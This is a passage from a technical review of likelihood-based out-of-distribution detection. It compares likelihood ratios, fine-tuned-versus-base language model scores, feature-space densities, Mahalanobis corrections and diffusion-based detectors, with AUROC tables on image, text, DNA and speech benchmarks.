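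Even those 150 bits include information unrelated to the ten classes. By the entropy identity, the average ratio over any dataset Q is KL(Q, p_0) − KL(Q, p), which measures how much better the main model fits Q than the background model does. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also fits the main model to the way the CIFAR photographs were selected, cropped and shrunk. CIFAR-100 was made in much the same way, so fine-tuning probably raises the likelihood of its images almost as much as that of CIFAR-10 images.

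The subtraction cannot supply class information that the main model never learned. Schirrmeister and colleagues tried to make the main model learn more by adding a training loss that penalises it for giving a Tiny Images picture a high likelihood relative to the general model. With this loss, the ratio's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.668 to 0.845, but the main model's likelihood alone reached 0.849, so the subtraction no longer helped. The gain may be specific to this test, because CIFAR-100 also comes from Tiny Images and the training outliers closely resembled the test data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the ratio still reached only 0.598.

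### Every ratio implies a guess about OOD data

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density ratio is the best possible score, but only if the second density is that of the actual OOD data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use this result to group many detectors together. Each compares the in-distribution density with an assumed density for the OOD data, which they call an OOD proxy.

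| Score | Assumed OOD data |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | all inputs equally likely |
| Ratio to a model of damaged copies | familiar data with random replacements |
| Ratio to a general image model | a broad collection of pictures |
| Likelihood corrected for file size | inputs that compress well |
| Ratio to a model that sees only nearby pixels | images with familiar textures but no familiar objects |

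If the assumed density p_0 is correct and a share α of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' theorem gives

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/p_0(x)).

For example, suppose one input in ten is OOD. An image that is nine times as likely under p_0 as under p then has a 50% chance of being OOD.

Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a fix for a flawed one, since the likelihood alone is a special case of it. They accept low density as a sign that an input is an outlier, but they distinguish being an outlier from coming from another source, which may well produce inputs that are not outliers.

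They also suggest defining the semantics of a dataset as the features that the proxy lacks. In the example of horses on grass, the horse photographs contain more grass than photographs in general. Grass therefore counts as semantic under a general background model, and the ratio would penalise a horse in a living room. That is a mistake if the detector is meant to find only new classes, but not if it is meant to find any change of source.

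Every detector must assume something about the OOD data, since none works for every OOD distribution. But it is hard to explain the success of training the background model on damaged copies as a good guess about what OOD data looks like, because handwritten digits do not look like noisy pictures of clothing. If they did, the digits' likelihood ratios would be clearly negative. Ren and colleagues found that these ratios clustered around zero, which means that the two models gave digits about the same likelihood.

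A perfect classifier trained to separate familiar data from the proxy would rank inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so one can estimate the ratio without modelling either density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this with a set of stand-in outliers as the proxy. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier to separate clean data from damaged copies. Its AUROC was 0.455 on MNIST, 0.508 on SVHN and 0.635 on unknown bacteria, far below the ratio of two generative models on both image sets. They suspect that features which reveal noise do not transfer to real OOD data. The comparison is not exact, because they tuned the classifier's noise rate separately, but it also suggests that the ratio works largely because two similar generative models make similar errors on unfamiliar inputs, and these errors cancel.

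### When subtraction does not help

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resultant* that a new score should never do worse than the likelihood it replaces, and that most proposed scores lack this guarantee. They tested the noise-based ratio with variational autoencoders instead of autoregressive models.

| Familiar / OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio to background model |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 |
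| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.678 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

The ratio again worked on FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it reached only 0.298, compared with 0.931 for Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++, so the method does not automatically work with a new architecture. A variational autoencoder's lower bound may fall short of the true likelihood by different amounts in the main and background models. The noise settings may also have suited one architecture better than the other.

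To compare a score with the likelihood, Li and colleagues take its average on familiar data minus its average on OOD data, and check whether this gap is at least as large as the likelihood's. They apply the test formally to a different ratio, between layers of a single model, but it is easy to apply to a background model too. Subtracting log p_0 changes the gap by

E_OOD[log p_0] − E_familiar[log p_0].

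The gap grows only if the background model assigns a higher average likelihood to the OOD data than to the familiar data. It does so when the OOD data are simpler, but usually not when they are more complex, as when a model trained on SVHN is tested on CIFAR-10.

Subtraction can improve detection even when it narrows the gap. In the diluted Gaussian example, it reduces the average lead of familiar inputs from 20 nats to 16, but it reduces the noise much more, so the AUROC rises from 0.64 to above 0.99. When SVHN was the familiar dataset, Schirrmeister and colleagues' ratio also improved on an already good likelihood, raising the AUROC from 0.983 to 1.000. The criterion reflects systematic differences between datasets but does not account for dilution.

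### Fine-tuned language models and their base models

For text, a suitable background model often exists already. Developers commonly make a specialised language model by fine-tuning a general "base" model, which means continuing its training on text from one domain. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) subtract a text's log-likelihood under the base model from its log-likelihood under the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning on legal documents made a new text much more likely, the text is probably legal too. The base model plays the same role as the general image model because it learned from a very wide range of writing.

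The idea is older than today's large models. In 2020, one team used it with two small recurrent networks, one of them trained on random combinations of words. In 2022, another team found that a ratio based on GPT-2 did worse than a competing method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the much larger Llama 2 and Mistral. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Familiar / OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio to base model |
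|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts / sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts / full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) / two other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 classes (CLINC150) / other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) / spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages (SMS) / spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

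Text length explains the extreme reversal in the first row. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from reviews, and each additional word lowers the total log-likelihood. This happens under both models, so the effect largely cancels in the ratio. Dividing by length might also have removed much of the reversal. Other methods also detect far-OOD text easily. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, achieved near-perfect detection using distances between embeddings from a base model with no fine-tuning.

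The near-OOD results are more impressive, especially compared with the 0.668 for CIFAR-100 images. This is probably because class information makes up a much larger share of a short text than of an image. A label from 150 equally common classes carries 7.2 bits, and a request of a few words may take only tens of bits in total. For a CIFAR-10 image, the label accounts for at most 0.05% of the total. Class labels still helped on the hardest set, CLINC150, where a detector that used them reached 0.982. The ratio scored 0.915 with a 13-billion-parameter base model, so a larger model did not help.

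The ratio was less reliable on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate mathematical questions from general ones using a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13 on two sets of general questions, and 0.97 on a third. They attribute the failures to the questions being short and uninformative, but that would explain AUROCs near 0.5, not values so far below it.

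To fix this, Zhang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model answer the question and then score the answer, because a mathematics model tends to answer an everyday question with needless calculations. The ratio for the answer alone reached 0.64, 0.61 and 0.92 on the same three sets, and between 0.89 and 0.99 for a model fine-tuned on law. Scoring the answer given the question worked better for mathematics (0.74 to 0.99) but failed for law (0.005 to 0.39). They recommend scoring the answer alone because its values stayed above 0.5 throughout, but they made this choice after seeing the results.

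The ratio also did worse than the likelihood on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that these messages often contain deliberate misspellings, unlike the natural language that the base model describes. Both models give misspelled words a low probability, so the subtraction removes the evidence that a message is spam. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on spam before using it as the background model, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000. Detection was perfect once the background model matched the OOD data, but this required examples of spam.

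The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the ratio among methods for detecting OOD text. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues object that it requires too much computation and assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. The spam messages support the second objection. Many developers already have both models, which saves the computation of training them, but they still have to run every text through two large networks.

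Differences in length may also inflate results on text. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested scores based on a language model's internal representations, rather than likelihood ratios, on the same collection of text messages. One score's AUROC for separating spam from ordinary messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the messages were matched for length. Another's fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so length does not explain all successful detection. The matched comparison kept 30% of the messages, because spam and ordinary messages differ so much in length.

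## Scoring learned features instead of pixels

Subtracting a background model's likelihood helps only if the shared dimensions contribute almost equally to both scores. An alternative is to remove those dimensions and measure the likelihood of what remains. Researchers can't pick out the informative pixels of a photograph, so they score features computed by a trained network, hoping that these depend more on objects and less on texture and smoothness.

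### The last scale of a flow

Glow already separates its latent code by level of detail. The version that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained works at three scales. The first scale rearranges a 32 × 32 image into a 16 × 16 grid with more values per position, transforms it, outputs half of the values as z_1 and passes on the rest. The second scale does the same on an 8 × 8 grid to produce z_2, and the third outputs everything that is left, on a 4 × 4 grid, as z_3. With even splits, the three parts have 1,536, 768 and 768 entries. The log-likelihood splits in the same way:

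log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x),

where c_i is the log density of z_i plus the volume term of scale i.

The object in an image depends mostly on z_3. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined z_3 from a CIFAR-10 image with z_1 and z_2 from an image of a house number and ran the flow backwards, the result showed the CIFAR-10 object. When they kept z_3 fixed and adjusted z_1 and z_2 to make the image as likely as possible, the fine detail blurred and only the overall shape remained.

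The contribution c_3 also depends much more on the training data. Its average correlation between Glow models trained on different datasets was 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full log-likelihood. But c_1 and c_2 vary over a much wider range than c_3, so they dominate the sum.

Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore used c_3 alone as the score. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

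| OOD data | All scales | 16 × 16 only | 8 × 8 only | 4 × 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 |

Ignoring three quarters of the latent code removed the reversal on SVHN without a background model, but the gain on CIFAR-100 was much smaller. Subtracting the general Glow model's last-scale score raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 further, to 0.661, so even the last scale probably contains variation that all images share. It also lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 0.836.

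Likelihood training does little to make a flow learn about classes at any scale, and selecting a scale cannot add information the flow never learned. Most later work therefore takes its features from a separate network.

### Likelihood on embeddings

"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" blocks RealNVP's shortcuts with new masks and bottlenecks, and also tests the model on features instead of pixels. The experiment passes images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trains RealNVP on the resulting embeddings of 1,792 features. CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN each serve in turn as the training dataset, with the other two treated as OOD.

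RealNVP gave SVHN the highest likelihoods on raw pixels, whichever dataset it was trained on. When it was trained on embeddings instead, its training dataset always had the highest average likelihood. The AUROCs were close to 1 for the models trained on SVHN and CelebA, but the model trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.73 against SVHN, even though the two datasets look very different.

The improvement must come more from the kind of feature than from the smaller number of dimensions. An embedding has 58% as many dimensions as a 32 × 32 colour image. Shrinking the diluted Gaussian example to 58% of its dimensions, while keeping the ten informative ones, would raise the AUROC only from 0.64 to 0.68.

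In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to test the idea on larger photographs. Like a continuous normalizing flow, the model computes an embedding's log-likelihood by following a differential equation that turns the embedding into noise.

Changing the type of density model was not enough. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Likelihood became a useful score when the same kind of model was trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

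In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar dataset and four other collections as OOD data. They compared three encoders (networks that compute embeddings), all trained without class labels and producing 768 features each. They also compared the diffusion likelihood with two simpler scores: the distance to the 50th-nearest training embedding, and the size of the part of an embedding outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The first three numeric columns are average AUROCs over the four collections.

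| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Likelihood, iNaturalist only | Likelihood, ImageNet-O only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.414 | 0.664 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.798 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.993 | 0.860 |

Switching encoders changed the average by up to 0.29, while switching scores changed it by at most 0.03. MAE and DINO have the same architecture and training images but are trained on different tasks. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, which probably encourages it to learn local texture, as likelihood training on pixels does. DINO learns to produce matching features for different crops of one image, so its features can leave out much of the detail that differs between crops. With MAE features, the likelihood was higher for iNaturalist's plants and animals than for familiar images more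 often than not.

DINOv2's lead over DINO is harder to interpret, because its training set was also far larger.

Features from a classifier can work better still. With a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, the diffusion likelihood averaged 0.952, or 0.964 when the diffusion model also received the classifier's predicted class. But with five other classifiers, the likelihood without class information did worse than nearest neighbours. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional encoders may need a larger density model because they have 2,048 or more features. That can only be part of the reason, because one of the five was a transformer with 768 features.

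The encoder also has to suit the subject. In a test on microscope images of tissue, healthy samples were in-distribution and samples with tumours were OOD. The likelihood reached 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images, but only 0.613 with DINO, trained on everyday photographs.

### Mahalanobis distance and its correction

Dilution can return in feature space. The clearest example involves Mahalanobis distance, a common score that amounts to a Gaussian log-likelihood over a classifier's features. For each class k, one computes the mean μ_k of the training features. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The distance of an embedding z from class k is

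MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

The Gaussian log density is −½ MD_k(z) plus a constant shared by all classes and inputs. The class with the smallest distance is therefore the one with the highest log-likelihood, and the detector flags inputs whose smallest distance is large.

If λ_d is the variance of the features along the d-th eigenvector of Σ and l_d is the input's deviation from the class mean in that direction, the distance becomes

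MD(z) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d.

For a familiar input scored against its own class, each term averages about 1, however small the variance in that direction, so a direction in which the features hardly vary counts as much as one in which they vary widely. The score is a sum of squares, like the one in the Gaussian example, and it has the same weakness when only a few directions carry the signal.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed this in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the greatest variance, but about the same along the rest. The remaining directions still contributed much of the total distance, and the AUROC for separating the two datasets was 0.750.

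Their correction applies the idea of a background model to features. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance under it:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).

Apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the relative distance is the log-likelihood ratio between class k and the training data as a whole. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3 along one direction, with variance 1 within each class. The variance over all the data is then 10. An input at 3 has a distance of 0 from its class and 0.9 from the overall mean, so its relative distance is −0.9. An unfamiliar input at 0 has a distance of 9 from either class and 0 from the overall mean, so its relative distance is 9. Along a direction in which all classes have the same mean and variance, an unusual value adds the same amount to both distances, so it doesn't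 change the relative distance.

In a simulation with one informative dimension and many shared ones, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.000. The next table shows its effect on real near-OOD data. For the bacteria test, the researchers trained BERT, a language-model architecture, on DNA.

| Familiar / OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | trained on CIFAR-100 only | 0.749 | 0.810 |
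| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained, not fine-tuned | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC150 / other requests | BERT, pretrained, not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC150 / other requests | BERT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Known / unknown bacteria | trained on known bacteria only | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Known / unknown bacteria | BERT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

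The subtraction helped most when the features came from a general-purpose network. After fine-tuning on the familiar classes, the plain distance did slightly better on images and text. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the shared features, leaving little for the subtraction to cancel.

Bacteria are the exception. In the network trained only on known bacteria, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 early in training to 0.531 by the end, while accuracy on new sequences from known bacteria rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. Good classification therefore does not guarantee features that suit an uncorrected Gaussian score.

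The subtraction also means that an input gets no penalty if it is unusual only in the shared directions. This is right for finding new classes, but not when the goal is to detect any change in the data's source. Nor does the subtraction produce the best possible weighting of directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. On a near-OOD benchmark, this adjustment raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798, and it also improved the relative distance.

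### What a classifier leaves out

A dimension that does not vary among the known classes may still distinguish a new class from them. Training a classifier does not reward keeping that dimension, so the training that removes irrelevant background can also remove the evidence that a detector needs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used images of dogs as OOD data. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

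Li and colleagues divide the errors of feature-based detectors into two main kinds. Some occur because familiar and OOD inputs have the same features, and others because irrelevant features obscure a difference. To estimate the first kind, they trained a linear classifier on features from both groups, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of other classes. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, its AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect. A nonlinear classifier might close some of that gap, so the figure is an estimate rather than a strict limit.

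To measure the second kind, they gave Mahalanobis distance only the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. For the two transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier.

Choosing those directions required the OOD data, and directions chosen for one OOD dataset worsened detection of others. The relative distance is meant to find the useful directions using only familiar data. It can identify directions that separate the known classes, but a new class may differ along other directions.

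Feature scores can also rank outliers as more typical than in-distribution images. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) reports Mahalanobis distances for CelebA faces, using the features of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.282, so the faces were usually closer to the training data than new CIFAR-100 images were. The AUROC was 0.772 when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 instead.

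The evidence conflicts on whether a better density model improves OOD detection once the features are fixed. On DINOv2 features, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models with higher likelihoods on familiar data also detected OOD data better. On ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues found that moving the covariance matrix of their Gaussians from its estimated value towards the identity matrix worsened the fit but steadily improved detection.

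Ding and colleagues varied the depth, learning rate and training time of one type of model, so a better fit probably meant a better-trained network. Li and colleagues instead changed how much each direction counts toward the distance. With the identity matrix, the distance is Σ l_d², so directions with little variance contribute almost nothing. That should help when OOD inputs differ mainly along high-variance directions, as CIFAR-10 images did in the test by Ren and colleagues.

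### Several encoders together

If every encoder discards some information, combining several may lose less. Bhuyan trained separate diffusion models on features from CLIP (trained to match images with captions), DINOv2 and a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC of the best-known version of each and of the combination, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions.

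| Features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

DINOv2 features work best for detecting new classes and worst for detecting corrupted images. They change little when an image is blurred or noisy, which is a weakness only if the detector is meant to flag such images.

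Bhuyan converts each encoder's log-likelihood into a p-value based on held-out familiar images, then takes the smallest. Suppose an image has p-values of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.30. The smallest is 0.01, and with three independent encoders a familiar image would get a minimum that low about 3% of the time. If the log-likelihoods were added instead, the two ordinary scores could mask the unusual one. Taking the minimum keeps the unusual score, but it also gives every encoder a chance to raise a false alarm.

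This tradeoff appeared when Bhuyan left out one encoder at a time. Removing ResNet-50 raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.943 to 0.953 but lowered it on CIFAR-10C from 0.961 to 0.834.

A simpler method, which used only the distance to the 50th-nearest training embedding in DINOv2 features, detected new classes better than the combination did. It reached 0.978 on SVHN and 0.976 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.867 on CIFAR-10C. As in Ding and colleagues' tests, a good encoder mattered more than an elaborate density model.

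### Features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained only on familiar images computes features as it removes noise. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses these features to supplement reconstruction error, which measures how accurately the model recovers an image after noise has been added.

Reconstruction error can reverse for much the same reason as likelihood. For an ideal denoiser, they prove that the average error on OOD images minus the average error on familiar ones equals

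(difference in how hard the two are to denoise) + (mismatch between the two distributions).

The mismatch is never negative, but a negative difference in difficulty can outweigh it. If the OOD images are plain enough, they therefore have lower error than the in-distribution images, despite being unfamiliar. The formula has the same structure as the entropy identity for likelihood.

Javid and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. Suppose the sheets lie at −1 and 1 along one axis. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts a position near 0. The squared error is about 1 for familiar points and 0 for OOD points.

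The denoiser's uncertainty still helps identify OOD points. With noise of variance 1, a noisy point at 0 is equally likely to have come from either sheet, and the variance of its possible original positions is 1. A noisy point at 1 has an 88% chance of coming from the nearer sheet, and the variance is 0.42. OOD points more often end up near the middle, where the uncertainty is greatest. For an ideal denoiser, this uncertainty is proportional to how much its output changes when the noisy input changes slightly.

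DUO measures a similar sensitivity in an intermediate layer. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the layer's features respond, and adds up the three largest components of that response. The final score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error. DUO uses rotated and flipped copies of familiar images to choose the layer, so tuning requires no OOD data.

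DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897 over 12 pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The best earlier diffusion method averaged 0.838, and a diffusion model's likelihood averaged 0.584. DUO still failed on some pairs, such as CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where it scored 0.544.

### When the relevant dimensions are known

In speech, we can sometimes tell which dimensions matter. If a child mispronounces one sound in a sentence, the evidence is mostly in the part of the recording that contains that sound. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the relevant dimensions makes likelihood-based detection work. The study computed the likelihood of each sound's own dimensions, with the rest of the recording as context, using a speech-generation flow trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings.

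The AUROC for separating mispronounced from correct sounds was 0.641. Subtracting a score computed under another condition, as in a likelihood ratio, raised it only to 0.668. Differences in speaker, microphone and background noise cannot fully explain these low values, since the context already supplies much of that information. Most of the likelihood of the sound itself probably still depends on fine acoustic detail that has little to do with pronunciation.

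The same flow learned to carry noise to speech along nearly straight paths. Measuring how far a path bends worked better, reaching 0.738, again after subtraction. A speech recogniser trained to identify sounds reached 0.915, so features learned for the task helped more than knowing which parts of the input to examine.

Another approach keeps the likelihoods of many parts of the input instead of choosing one part. A probabilistic circuit computes an input's probability in steps, multiplying the probabilities of separate groups of variables and averaging over alternatives. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the intermediate probabilities as a list. They average this list over a batch of inputs and measure how far the result is from the average the circuit predicts for familiar data.

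Each circuit was trained on one class of a dataset, and the other classes served as OOD data. On five tabular datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the list flagged 72% of OOD batches of ten, while the total likelihood flagged 28%. The list flagged only 4% of single OOD inputs, no more than chance, so the method does not help a classifier that must check inputs one at a time.

Keeping more numbers also lets more model error accumulate. The test wrongly flagged 18% of batches of 1,000 familiar MNIST digits when the images were shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and 82% at the full 28 × 28.

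### Which methods detect near-OOD images

Most of these methods can be compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images differ mainly in class. The studies used different networks and image sizes, so small differences in the table mean little. The two columns of figures are AUROCs, with the in-distribution dataset named first.

| Detector | Images from outside the familiar dataset | Labels for familiar data | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
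|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, full likelihood | Tiny Images, for starting weights | no | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Glow, last scale, trained with outliers | Tiny Images | no | 0.854 | 0.619 |
| DUO | none | no | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, classifier trained from scratch | none | yes | 0.897 | 0.810 |
| Three encoders combined | yes | no | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | yes | no | 0.976 | 0.930 |
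| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned ViT | yes | yes | 0.999 | 0.944 |

Every detector was worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. With 100 familiar classes, a new animal or vehicle is more likely to resemble one of them.

The detectors that did best in both directions used encoders trained on large outside collections. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images, which probably show many of the objects in CIFAR-100, so it has learned features that distinguish those objects even though the familiar dataset doesn't contain them. Without outside images, class labels made the largest difference in the harder direction, where the relative distance reached 0.810 and DUO reached 0.657.

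This advantage may be smaller when no encoder has been trained on data resembling the new classes. On unknown bacteria, the relative distance reached at most 0.720, even with a network pretrained on DNA. The likelihood ratio of two generative models trained directly on the sequences had reached 0.755 on the same benchmark without using class labels.
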